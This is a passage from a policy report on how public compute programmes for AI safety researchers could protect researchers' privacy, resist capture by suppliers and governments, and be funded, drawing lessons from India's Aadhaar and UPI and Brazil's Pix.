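A programme could also require researchers who receive free computing time to publish their results within, say, a year. This would stop a team from withholding a finding because it disappointed the funder or offended a developer, and it would save others from repeating failed experiments. But some safety research produces dangerous results, and a team that finds a cheap way to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons should not have to publish the method.

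An exception for hazardous findings could easily become a way to hide embarrassing ones. Neither the ministry that pays for the service nor the company whose model failed the test should decide what counts as hazardous. An independent panel could decide, and limit how long it withholds the details. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it, which is a sensible starting point for faults that a developer can repair. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the panel might have to withhold some methods for much longer. Even then, the team could publish which model it tested, what kind of weakness it found and how serious it was.

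## Could the operator watch the research?

A researcher using a public machine works on a computer that somebody else controls. People who depend on an identity system are in a similar position, because its operator handles their records. India's identity system, Aadhaar, is a useful guide because the Supreme Court examined in detail what the operator could learn about people, and the government has changed the rules several times since.

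### What an identity check records

When a bank or ration shop checks someone against Aadhaar, UIDAI keeps a record of the request. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the record identifies the organisation that asked, the intermediary that passed on the request and the device that took the fingerprint. It does not include the device's location or internet address, or the reason for the check, which the law forbids UIDAI to collect.

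Most of the judges called the system "purpose blind" and concluded that it did not tend to create a surveillance state. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud disagreed. He argued that if every database uses the same number, anyone with access to those databases can link them and reconstruct a person's life. He also thought the logs could show where someone had made transactions over the previous five years.

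Chandrachud is more convincing about what the records make possible. The purpose of a request from a cancer hospital is not hard to guess, and the hospital knows where its scanners are. But UIDAI would have to combine its log with the hospital's records to learn much more, and the majority pointed out that the law prohibits this. The two sides disagreed mainly about how far to trust that prohibition.

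### From welfare to banks and telephones

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original one. Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025) traces how it happened with Aadhaar, which began mainly as a way to reduce corruption in welfare. In 2013, after consulting the banking industry, UIDAI added a service that let outside companies confirm a customer's identity and address electronically. The central bank endorsed banks' use of the service the following year.

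Telephone companies came next. Vodafone began a trial in 2015, and all the major companies could register customers through Aadhaar by 2016. Reliance Jio, a new mobile network, signed up a million customers a day at its peak, and its owner repeatedly credited Aadhaar. Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016, which gave private companies of all sorts a legal basis for using the system. Some apps used it to run background checks on domestic workers.

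Most of these steps had a sensible justification. Many poor people lacked the documents that banks wanted, and taking a fingerprint was quicker than photocopying papers. But someone who enrolled in 2010 to collect subsidised grain could not have known that her employer might one day use the same system to check her.

### What the court allowed and what it stopped

In September 2018, the Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. The government could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits paid from central funds and could make taxpayers link it to their tax numbers. Schools could not demand it for admission.

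The court struck down the part of the Act that let companies check people's identities under a contract, because this would allow companies to exploit people's personal data commercially. It also overturned the government's order to link mobile numbers to Aadhaar. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Upcoming Aadhaar Bill*, the ruling also prohibited linking Aadhaar numbers to bank accounts.

The rules had let UIDAI keep its logs for six months and then archive them for five years. The court found six months more than enough, except where a court or a pending dispute required the records. It also said that people should have a chance to object before a court ordered UIDAI to release their information. For national security disclosures, it wanted a more senior official to decide, preferably with a judicial officer.

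### How private use returned

The limits on private companies lasted about five months. In March 2019, the government issued an emergency law, which Parliament replaced with an ordinary one that summer. PRS Legislative Research's *The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2019* explains that banks and telephone companies could again use Aadhaar if the use was voluntary and customers could show a passport or another approved document instead. UIDAI could also let other organisations run checks if they met its privacy and security standards.

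The same law strengthened some protections. District courts could no longer order disclosure; only a High Court or a higher court could. National security disclosures needed approval from a Secretary, the most senior rank in a ministry, but the law did not add the judicial officer the court had preferred. Individuals could also now file complaints about some offences themselves.

S. G. Vombatkere, a retired army officer, and Bezwada Wilson, a human rights activist, challenged the changes, arguing that they violated the 2018 judgment. In July 2019, the Supreme Court asked the government to respond. Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Ordinance* still listed the case as pending in October 2025.

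Meanwhile, private use has grown. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) opened identity checks to companies in fields such as online shopping, travel, hospitality and health care. A company has to apply through a government department and explain what it wants the checks for. UIDAI examines the request and the ministry decides.

UIDAI has also promoted "offline" checks, in which someone shares digitally signed details from her phone and no request goes to the central database. UIDAI's *Aadhaar offline verification Handbook* (2026) suggests using them at office entrances and housing estates, and for gig workers and borrowers. The number of organisations registered to use these checks rose from 100 in April 2026 to 300 in November, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *100 Entities Onboard to use Aadhaar-Based Offline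 Verification* (2026) and Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026).

Offline checks protect privacy better than the older kind because UIDAI gets no record of them and people can choose which details to share. But that choice means little to a delivery driver who must use the app to get through the gate.

Government use is expanding too. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reported that buyers of subsidised cooking gas would need a biometric check from October. The following month, Delhi's government authorised Aadhaar checks for a "Unified Data Platform" (Hindustan Times, *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform*, 2026). The name suggests the kind of linked database that worried Chandrachud, but the risk depends on which records it connects.

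A petition asks India's Supreme Court to narrow Aadhaar's role again by stopping its use as proof of citizenship, address or date of birth (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Seeks Centre, States' Response On Plea Against Using Aadhaar Card*).

A compute programme's records could also be put to new uses. An operator might collect detailed logs to keep its machines running, and a later government might decide to give them to the police, a ministry or a commercial partner. The operator's promises about how it will use its records last only as long as the rules behind them, but records that it has deleted or never collected can't be repurposed.

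### Leaks outside the central database

In January 2018, the reporter Rachna Khaira wrote in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, that it took 500 rupees and ten minutes to get access to the details of more than a billion Aadhaar holders. UIDAI called this "a case of misreporting", according to NDTV's *Aadhaar Data Fully Safe, No Breach Has Occurred*. The agency said it had given officials a search facility for handling complaints, that the facility worked only with someone's Aadhaar number, and that fingerprints and other biometric data were safe.

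A UIDAI official then filed a police complaint against Khaira. Newslaundry's *Govt denies Aadhaar database breach, refuses to withdraw FIR against journalist* (2018) reports that the government stood by the complaint when a member of parliament asked about it. This episode should worry independent evaluators, because their job is also to look for weaknesses and report them.

Another alleged leak was nearly as large. *Personal Data of Aadhar Registered Users* (Ministry of Electronics and IT, 2023) contains a parliamentary question about the American security company Resecurity's claim that personal data on about 815 million Indians had appeared for sale online. Two months later, a minister was asked about Aadhaar data on the dark web and replied that there had been no breach of UIDAI's central database (Ministry of Electronics and IT, *Leakage of Aadhaar Data on Dark Web*, 2024). Another minister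 said the same in December 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

These denials may well be true, but they cover only one place from which data can leak, and the source makes little difference to the person whose address is on sale. SFLC.in blames many leaks on the outside organisations that handle people's details, and argues that UIDAI did not subject them to proper independent audits. India's state auditor had already criticised UIDAI in CAG (2021) for not verifying the infrastructure of the organisations that send it requests.

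Public compute often also involves outside organisations, such as the suppliers in India's pool. If a supplier's employee copied a researcher's files, the ministry could still truthfully say that nobody had broken into its own application portal.

### What a compute operator can see

UIDAI is not supposed to know why anyone is checking an identity. A compute programme usually asks applicants for their purpose at the start, because officials need it to choose between them. Suppose Alice uses her eight GPUs to test whether an open-weight model deceives its users. The operator could see the following:

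| Information | In Alice's case | Why the operator has it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Her name, e-mail address and employer | To open an account and contact her |
| Stated purpose | A proposal that names the model and the behaviour she is testing | To decide whether to give her a grant |
| Job logs | Eight GPUs for 30 days, with the name and timing of each job | To share out the machine and measure her use |
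| Stored files | Her test questions, the model's answers and a draft of her paper | To keep her work between jobs |
| Data during processing | Questions and answers in the memory of the chips | Because ordinary chips work on unencrypted data |

The operator can infer a good deal from the job logs alone. A run on 128 GPUs for five days is probably training, while hundreds of short jobs look more like tests. If Alice queries a closed model over the internet, the operator can see which company's servers she is connecting to. It can't normally read those messages in transit, but her files may contain copies.

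Other users may see some of this too, because Slurm, the scheduling program, lets all users list one another's jobs unless the operator changes a setting. If Alice names a job after the company she is investigating, someone from that company with an account on the same machine could notice. Slurm also keeps job records indefinitely unless the operator sets it to delete them.

Commercial cloud companies promise not to access customers' data without permission unless they need to keep the machines working or the law compels them, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) adds that these companies know how many chip-hours a customer has used and on what type of chip, but that confidentiality clauses stop them from examining exactly what the customer is doing. These promises restrain honest companies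 but do not make it technically impossible for an administrator to open a file.

### Why an evaluator might worry

An evaluator's unpublished files can be valuable to other people. If Alice has found a way to make a widely used model help with cyberattacks, a thief could use the method before anyone fixes the flaw. The model's developer might want to see her files early to fix the flaw, but could also use them to prepare a rebuttal or fix only the examples in her paper.

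Test questions need protection for a different reason. If they leak into the training data for a developer's next model, that model may answer them correctly because it has seen them before. Alice would then have to write new questions, but might not realise it. Questions about biological weapons can also be dangerous in themselves.

The host government may also dislike what Alice finds. In India, for example, it would be awkward for the government if a researcher using the subsidised GPUs showed that one of Sarvam's state-funded models gave dangerous medical advice. An official who could read her draft could question her grant before she published. Even if nobody looked, Alice might choose a less sensitive topic because she couldn't be sure her work was private.

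Private suppliers that develop their own AI models also create a conflict of interest. An evaluator who tests Google's models on Google's machines has to trust the staff who run the machines to keep her work from the staff who build the models.

### Why the operator needs to know something

Operators have a duty to prevent misuse. Some safety experiments involve removing a model's safeguards, and the same work could help a criminal. Taxpayers are also entitled to know that researchers use safety grants for safety research. *Oversight for Frontier AI* proposes that companies selling large amounts of computing power should identify their customers, much as banks do. The case for such checks seems at least as strong for a public programme that gives computing power away.

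The operator can do much of this monitoring without reading anyone's files. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the amount of computing power a customer uses can rule out some kinds of AI development. For example, a researcher with 480 GPU-hours cannot have trained even a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

But total GPU-hours are almost useless for detecting small-scale misuse. The same 480 GPU-hours would be enough for about 50 fine-tuning attacks like the longest one by O'Brien and colleagues. Even *Oversight for Frontier AI* acknowledges that chip-hours reveal little about what a customer is doing, and expresses hope that other measurements can be found that would help without invading the customer's privacy.

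The operator could not reliably identify misuse by reading the files either, because a criminal and a safety researcher might fine-tune the same model on the same dangerous text, with code that looks identical. They differ in who they are and what they do with the result. Checking people carefully before giving them access is therefore a better use of the operator's effort than watching everything they do afterwards. If there is good evidence of misuse, the operator can suspend the account and ask for permission to examine particular files.

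### Protections and their limits

Deleting logs early is the easiest protection. To show that Alice used her grant, the operator needs to keep only her total of 5,760 GPU-hours and perhaps the dates. It could delete the names and times of individual jobs after six months, the limit the Supreme Court set for UIDAI. This would not stop an administrator from watching her while she worked, and the operator would have to delete its backups too.

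The operator could also separate names from usage records. One office would check each researcher's identity and assign a random account number, and the people running the machine would see only the number. Connecting a researcher with her jobs would require two officials to cooperate or a court to order it. But every country has few safety researchers. If only one group is known to study deception in a certain model, an administrator could guess from the file names whose account it was.

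Encryption can protect files in transit and in storage. Most operators already encrypt data on its way to the machine, and many encrypt their disks. Alice can also encrypt her stored files with her own key, but ordinary chips need the unencrypted data to calculate, and an administrator with full control of the machine can then copy it from memory.

"Confidential computing" is designed to close this gap. It uses processors that prevent the administrator from reading a job's memory. Before Alice sends any data, the processor produces a signed statement of what software it is running. Her computer sends the key only if the signature is valid and the software is what she expects. The administrator can still see how long the job runs and how many GPUs it uses, but not her questions or the model's answers.

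The same technology might help with the problem of misuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains how a customer could prove selected facts about a job, such as how much computing power or which dataset it used, without showing anyone the code or data. Alice could prove that she had run the experiment described in her proposal. However, this use is at an early stage, and the paper calls for more work to make sure it doesn't slow jobs down much.

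Confidential computing also depends on the hardware. The H100 was Nvidia's first data-centre GPU to support it fully, so CAIS's older A100s cannot offer the same protection. The CPU has to support it as well, and the one built into the GH200 chips in Isambard-AI and JUPITER does not appear to. The H100s in India's pool could work if suppliers paired them with suitable CPUs and turned the protection on.

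Even suitable hardware cannot completely keep its owner out. In 2025, academics demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from these protected processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. A curious administrator is unlikely to go to that trouble, but a determined government agency might.

The law has to protect whatever the technology leaves exposed. A statute could require a court order before the operator hands over research files and give the researcher a chance to object first, as India's Supreme Court required for Aadhaar. It should also forbid voluntary sharing, since a ministry doesn't need a court order if the operator is willing to share the files. National security is the hardest case, because the researcher may never learn of the request, and the official who approves it may work for the government her research has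 embarrassed.

An outside auditor could look for abuses that researchers cannot see. Each time an administrator opened a user's files, the system would record who did it and why, and immediately send the auditor a copy so that nobody could change the record unnoticed. The audit would have to cover private suppliers, or it would repeat the weakness that India's state auditor found in the supervision of Aadhaar. The auditor should also have the power to publish its findings without the ministry's approval.

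The next table compares Aadhaar with AI machines that researchers share today.

| Protection | Aadhaar | Shared AI machines |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention of logs | Yes, six months for UIDAI's own logs | Possible with existing software, but not the default in Slurm |
| Names kept apart from usage | Partly, because UIDAI does not record the purpose of a check | Unusual, because accounts normally belong to named people and projects |
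| Encryption during processing | Not a protection the court relied on | Available on some commercial clouds, but probably not on Isambard-AI or JUPITER |
| Court orders for disclosure | Yes, with an exception for national security | Mostly a matter of general law and the terms of use |
| Outside auditor | Yes, though its supervision of outside organisations has been weak | Common for general security, but less so for administrators' access to research files |

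Some of these protections are already in routine use. Microsoft has rented out H100s with confidential computing since 2024. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, holds a security certification that requires regular outside audits. These audits check whether an organisation manages its risks properly, so they are better at finding an unlocked server room than at catching an official who read a draft paper out of curiosity. It is harder to establish how long public AI machines keep their job logs, or how often their administrators open users' files.

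An operator could answer the second question for each user. According to UIDAI's handbook, its app shows people a history of the checks made on their identity. A compute service could similarly show Alice every time a staff member opened her files.

She can also keep her most sensitive work off the shared machine. If the model is small enough for one GPU, she could run her secret test questions on a computer in her own office and use the public service for everything else. For the largest open-weight models, she would have to trust the operator or skip some of the tests.

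## Who ends up controlling publicly backed infrastructure?

An operator could keep every researcher's files private and still let a company or a minister decide which research gets done. Capture means that a public system comes to serve a firm, an industry or the government of the day instead of its stated users. In India, critics of UPI and Aadhaar worry mostly about the influence of private companies. In Brazil, the United States government accuses the central bank of running Pix in a way that harms private companies.

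### Two apps on an open network

Any company that NPCI approves can offer a UPI app, but two apps handle more than three-quarters of the payments. In October 2026, PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, had 45.1% of UPI payments by number and Google Pay had 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Their combined share had fallen from 85.1% to 77% in two years, with Google Pay losing 5.5 percentage points and PhonePe losing 2.6.

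In November 2020, NPCI ruled that no outside company's app could handle more than 30% of UPI payments, measured over the preceding three months. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. Weeks before that deadline, NPCI extended it by two years. Its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) cited UPI's "present usage and future potential" and urged other banks and companies to reach more customers. In December 2024, NPCI extended the deadline again, to 31 December 2026. The limit does not cover banks' own UPI apps, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle.

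By 30 November 2026, a third extension looked likely. A person familiar with the matter told Business Standard that NPCI had not decided, and that any extension would probably be shorter than the earlier ones. The merchant fee, which shops pay to accept digital payments, would have given smaller apps money to win customers, but it has not returned. NPCI might also raise the limit, though PhonePe would still be five percentage points over a limit of 40%.

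Enforcement would only require an app that reached the limit to stop signing up new users. Its existing users could carry on as before. If PhonePe's customers kept making the same number of payments, total UPI payments would have to grow by half before PhonePe's share fell to 30%. At growth of 20% a year, that would take a little over two years. Without enforcement, if the apps' shares kept falling at the pace of the last two years, PhonePe would need more than eleven years to reach 30%, and Google Pay would need about eight months.

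PhonePe's founders think the limit is unnecessary. Sameer Nigam, the chief executive, argues that UPI has 450 million users and that rivals are free to compete for the 600 million people who haven't joined. Some evidence supports him, since all the other apps together raised their share from 14.9% to 23% in two years. Rahul Chari, the chief technology officer, calls the danger of relying on one app "a solved engineering problem", because customers can replace any UPI app with another. His argument is weaker. One customer can install another app in minutes, but PhonePe handles more than 350 million payments a day, so a failure on a busy evening would send a huge number of people to its rivals at once.

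The extensions don't prove that the two companies control NPCI. NPCI had a legitimate reason to hesitate, because enforcing the limit would prevent people from joining the app they preferred. But this reason becomes stronger as an app grows, so a regulator that waits until a company is dominant may no longer be able to act without annoying the public.

### Cloud and chip companies in public compute

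A public compute programme can become dependent on its suppliers in the same way. The NAIRR pilot in the United States had about $30 million of federal money and $80 million in private contributions, so 73% of the total was private. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, together more than 60% of the private contributions.

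Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed. All eight companies build AI models, so a safety researcher on the pilot could easily end up testing a contributor's product with that contributor's help. OpenAI's offer, for example, included up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic.

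The $80 million probably overstates what the companies gave up, because donating spare computing time costs a cloud company less than the list price. It is a better estimate of what the government would have to spend if the donors left.

There does not seem to be a public case of a contributor using the pilot to block a study it found unwelcome. But a donor can influence research less overtly by choosing what to donate. Anthropic, for example, initially offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change. Someone who wanted to test whether Claude deceives its users would have needed another source of money.

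India pays its suppliers instead of relying on gifts, which gives it more say over what they provide. Supply was still concentrated at the start. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, offered 9,216 of the 18,693 GPUs (49%) in the first round of bidding, a larger share than PhonePe has of UPI. Nvidia made most of the GPUs, as well as the chips in Isambard-AI and JUPITER.

Leaving a dominant compute supplier would be much harder for researchers than leaving PhonePe would be for shoppers. Besides moving their files, researchers might have to rewrite software and find a hundred connected GPUs elsewhere. If Yotta withdrew, India's other suppliers could not absorb all its users at once.

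A programme can buy its own machines so that no cloud company can end a researcher's access, but it would still depend on Nvidia for replacements.

### The industry behind India Stack

Companies can also influence a public system by helping to design it, before it has users. Samdub makes this case about India in Phenomenal World. In the 1990s and 2000s, Indian software companies earned most of their money from routine work for Western clients. Then foreign companies began hiring Indian engineers directly. IBM's Indian workforce grew from 5,000 in 2002 to 130,000 in 2010. Cloud computing was also reducing the routine work available.

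Some Indian software entrepreneurs decided to focus on selling to Indians. In 2013 they founded iSPIRT, a think tank that wanted to turn India into a "product nation". The main obstacle was that only about 12% of Indians were online. Aadhaar and, later, UPI offered a way to reach the others, because start-ups could use them to identify customers and take payments cheaply.

In 2015, the Indian government required its departments to publish interfaces through which other programs could use their systems. iSPIRT called the collection IndiaStack and promoted it to start-ups. After the Aadhaar Act of 2016, a new industry of intermediaries appeared between Aadhaar and private companies, and iSPIRT insiders ran or funded many of them. In November 2016, the government abolished banknotes that made up 86% of the value of cash in circulation. The number of digital payments rose sixfold in two months.

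The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling interrupted this business, but a new law allowed much of it to resume the following year. Samdub cites a report by the news site Entrackr, based on leaked audio, that iSPIRT and a company called Khosla Labs knew about the law in advance. This doesn't show that they wrote it, but ration-card holders in Jharkhand are unlikely to have had the same warning.

Defenders of the Indian systems see nothing wrong with companies profiting from them. iSPIRT argued early on that successful companies build private products on public goods, as Google built on research at Stanford University. On this view, a payment system is of little use without private apps. The public gains too. The Economist reported that cheaper identity checks might let a lender serve more than 500 million Indians instead of the richest 15 million. Private apps also helped UPI spread.

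This is a good defence of UPI. UPI is free for the payer, cash is still available, and most users seem to want the system. The defence is weaker for Aadhaar, because welfare agencies stopped offering other ways to collect benefits, so poor people had to enrol in a database that companies later used to find customers. Samdub adds that much of the start-up boom has served rich city-dwellers, with services such as ten-minute grocery delivery. A venture capital report described the poorest billion Indians as "unmonetizable".

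Samdub's evidence shows that the software industry had unusual access and benefited from it. It shows less clearly whether the systems would have looked very different without that access, since governments have their own reasons to want identity databases. For example, the party that won power in 2014 had opposed Aadhaar but then adopted it to tackle corruption in the bureaucracy.

### A compute programme that owns shares

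Companies that want to train models on a national compute programme are the ones most likely to shape it. In India, two of them, Sarvam and BharatGen, may already receive nearly all of the subsidies.

The government also plans to become a shareholder in Sarvam. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported in June 2026, citing the Economic Times, that the state would probably receive a stake of 1% to 2%. Sarvam had paid for its subsidised GPUs partly by issuing debt that must later convert into shares. At the company's valuation of about $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Sarvam's subsidy was 2.47 billion rupees, or about $27 million at 90 rupees to the dollar, so the state would get back between about half of the subsidy and slightly more than all of it.

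In December, the IndiaAI Mission went further and led a $27 million investment in Soket AI, according to Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026). Soket is one of 12 organisations the mission chose to build foundation models. Soket released the parameters of its first model, EKA-1, on the day of the announcement. It is developing the model for use in banking, cybersecurity and defence, among other fields.

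A subsidy with shares attached is better for taxpayers than the same subsidy without, because they benefit if the company becomes valuable. But IndiaAI also decides who gets GPUs. Suppose Alice wants to find out whether EKA-1 will help with cyberattacks. The model's 26 billion parameters take up 52 gigabytes, so she could run simple tests on a single 80-gigabyte GPU of her own. A thorough test of what it can do as an agent might take 8,100 GPU-hours, and she would have to request them from a committee under the body that had just invested in the model's maker.

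The financial motive to refuse her is small, because the Sarvam stake would be worth less than 3% of the mission's original budget. Pride may matter more, because the IndiaAI Mission itself announced EKA-1 in November 2026, and an official who has publicly praised a model would be uncomfortable paying for evidence that it is dangerous. No public evidence suggests that IndiaAI has rejected a project for this reason.

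Building Indian models was one of the mission's aims from the beginning, so it would also be unfair to say the large grants diverted money meant for researchers. In India, as in Europe's AI Factories, safety researchers are asking to join a programme that governments designed largely for industry, so they need rules that guarantee them a place.

### Pix and its central bank

Brazil's central bank owns and runs Pix, and also regulates the banks and companies that compete with it. One advantage is that the central bank could order large banks to join, while a private operator would have had to persuade them. Another is that the central bank has no shareholders who want higher fees.

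The objection is that a regulator should not run a service that competes with the companies it regulates. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened to the public, Brazil's central bank ordered Visa and Mastercard to suspend payments through WhatsApp, a messaging app used by a vast number of Brazilians. The bank said it needed to assess the risks to competition and privacy. It allowed the service the following March, when Pix was already well established. The central bank may have had good reasons for the delay, but it is hard to tell whether its interest in Pix also played a part.

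The United States has turned this objection into a trade dispute. It began an investigation in July 2025, and its trade office concluded in June 2026 that Brazil had treated competing payment companies unfairly. Besides the central bank's double role, the office objected to four Pix rules listed by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank: large institutions must take part, banking apps must display Pix prominently, individuals pay nothing, and fees for businesses are capped. The central bank defends these rules as ways to spread the system, lower costs and reach people banks had neglected.

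The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) replied that most participants had joined voluntarily and that American firms were welcome. Google Pay had been the largest payment initiator on Pix (a company that starts payments from customers' accounts at other institutions), and Visa also had permission to operate. Brazil pointed out that the US Federal Reserve also runs an instant payment system, FedNow, while helping to regulate American banks. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint about the double role, but not to the complaint about compulsion, because American banks can choose whether to join FedNow.

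The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2026), which represents American technology companies, took a more moderate position than the US government. It praised Pix for expanding digital commerce and asked Brazil to separate the central bank's roles as regulator and operator. It also opposed a Brazilian bill that would require phone makers to open their contactless-payment chips to Pix on the central bank's terms.

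Separating the payment system from Brazil's central bank would reduce the conflict of interest, but if it were done as in India, Brazilians might be left with a private operator that they couldn't question. NPCI is separate from India's central bank, but it rejects freedom-of-information requests.

In July 2026, USTR (2026), the American trade office, announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. Its complaints included electronic payments, ethanol, corruption and illegal logging, so it is impossible to tell how much of the tariff is due to Pix. On 25 November, the office proposed further duties on Brazilian aircraft and sugar. According to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026), Brazil responded that the aim was to force changes to its rules on Pix, among other things, and that it would not give in. A hearing is due on 14 January 2027.

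A foreign government can therefore put pressure on public infrastructure even when the local government is content with it. The same trade office has also criticised India's UPI rules, according to the Atlantic Council. A public compute programme that favoured local suppliers could attract similar complaints, and one that depends on American chips would find it harder to resist them.

### Governments and their own evaluators

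A government that pays for AI evaluation can change what the evaluators study. Britain and the United States both did so in 2025.

That February, Britain changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The government told it to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, so the department that houses AISI was also seeking a partnership with a company whose models AISI tests.

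AISI kept its research on models that might escape human control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers in this field. Public bodies, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic supported the project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined them in February 2026. Researchers who study bias have lost a possible partner since AISI changed its name. Outside researchers who study dangerous abilities may be better off than before because of this funding, although more of their support now comes from AI companies.

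The US AI Safety Institute changed more sharply. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to its creation. In March, the institute's parent agency sent its outside research partners a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June, the commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation.

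CAISI still tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, through voluntary agreements with developers, and in early 2026 it added a programme on standards for AI agents. Its duties now also include assessing rival countries' AI systems and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025 it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The findings may be correct, but a reader in another country could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would publish an equally harsh report on an American model.

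Ministers could make these changes quickly because no law fixed the duties of AISI or CAISI. Brazil's central bank, which operates Pix, is better protected from a change of government than either institute. Its governor and directors have had fixed four-year terms since 2021, and a new president normally has to work with the previous president's choice of governor for two years. The bank may still have too much power over its competitors.

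A change of remit could also affect independent researchers. If a compute programme had let AISI define "safety" for its grants, a university group studying bias would have become ineligible for GPUs in February 2025. A government that disliked research on deception or loss of control could exclude those subjects in the same way.

### Four safeguards

An independent board, several suppliers, a fixed share of computing time reserved for safety work, and published conflicts of interest would each protect against a different kind of pressure.

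| Safeguard | Whose influence it limits most | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board | Ministers and officials | The government appoints its friends or cuts the budget |
| Several suppliers | Cloud companies | Every supplier depends on the same chip maker |
| Fixed share for safety work | Companies that want the GPUs for their own models | Officials count ordinary product testing as safety work |
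| Published conflicts of interest | Donors, reviewers and the state as a shareholder | Everyone knows about a conflict and nobody acts on it |

A board would need fixed terms that outlast an election, and the power to define safety research and choose projects. Neither the ministry nor the suppliers should hold a majority. Finding members would be difficult, because the people who understand safety research best often want the GPUs themselves. Researchers from other countries could fill some of the seats, and members could leave the room when the board discusses their own institution's proposal.

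UPI is a good argument for limiting suppliers' shares from the first contract. A programme that rented 2,000 GPUs and allowed no company to provide more than 30% would still have at least 1,400 if its largest supplier left. A supplier could still offer 600 in one place, which is plenty for a 128-GPU training run. The limit would probably raise the average price, since the programme would sometimes have to refuse the cheapest offer. At least one supplier should have no large stake in a model developer.

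The right fixed share depends on the size of the machine. On Isambard-AI, 5% would cover the estimated needs of British safety researchers. For India, 1% of the pool's nominal capacity would be 3.3 million GPU-hours a year. The operator could offer any time safety researchers leave unused to other users at short notice, which would make the reservation easier to defend. The share should apply to the GPU-hours researchers receive, because they could get far less than a promised 5% if a committee takes six months to review each application.

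Publishing conflicts of interest is the cheapest of the four measures and could begin immediately. A programme could list each supplier's investments in AI developers, each donor's conditions, the government's shareholdings and each proposal reviewer's recent funding. It would then need a rule for acting on the list. For example, because IndiaAI had invested in Soket, it could send Alice's proposal to reviewers outside the mission and publish their reasons if they rejected it.

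The fixed share would probably help safety researchers most in programmes like India's and Europe's, where industry is the main customer. In Britain and the United States, where ministers have already rewritten the evaluators' duties, an independent board with powers set in law is more urgent. Even a well-designed board would depend on the government for money.

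## Who pays, year after year?

Somebody has to pay for a public system every year after ministers announce it. India made UPI free for shops in 2020 and has argued ever since about who should cover the costs. Brazil and Aadhaar's operator found steadier funding. Public compute costs far more per user than any of these systems, and so far it has depended mostly on government budgets.

### How UPI became free

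Shops once paid a fee on UPI payments, similar to the one they pay on card sales. BloombergQuint's *NPCI Revises Merchant Discount Rates For BHIM UPI Transactions* reported that NPCI was simplifying the fee to 0.30%, capped at 100 rupees, from October 2019. Shops had previously paid up to 0.65% on larger payments.

The new rate lasted three months. In January 2020, according to PIB, the government changed the payments and tax laws to set the fee at zero for UPI and for RuPay, India's own debit card network. It wanted people to use less cash.

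Banks and apps still had costs, so the government began to subsidise them. For the 2024–25 financial year, it offered 0.15% of the value of payments of up to 2,000 rupees made to small merchants, according to PMIndia, the prime minister's website. If Alice bought groceries for 400 rupees at a corner shop, the subsidy would be 0.6 rupees. The government pays the shop's bank, which shares the money with Alice's bank and the other companies involved. There is no subsidy for payments to large merchants.

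A bank receives the last fifth of its claim only if it meets reliability targets. A compute programme could likewise hold back part of a supplier's payment until the supplier's GPUs have worked as promised.

The table gives the government's figures for UPI and RuPay together. India's financial year runs from April to March.

| Financial year | Stage | Billion rupees |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Paid | 13.9 |
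| 2022–23 | Paid | 22.1 |
| 2023–24 | Paid | 36.3 |
| 2024–25 | First budget, then revised | 14.4, then 20.0 |
| 2025–26 | First budget, then revised | 4.4, then 22.0 |
| 2026–27 | First budget | 20.0 |

Banks could not have planned around these amounts. Indian Startup News reported the 2024–25 budget increase partway through the year. The next year began with a much deeper cut, to 4.37 billion rupees, which The Week's *Subsidy outlay of Rs 437 cr for UPI RuPay transactions* (2025) linked to growing calls for a fee. The government later raised the sum fivefold, to 21.96 billion, according to TelecomLive's *Govt cuts outlay for UPI, RuPay incentive scheme by nearly 10%*. Kawale (2026) reported the latest cut, of 8.9%, in *Budget 2026*, although the number of payments was still rising.

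### What UPI costs

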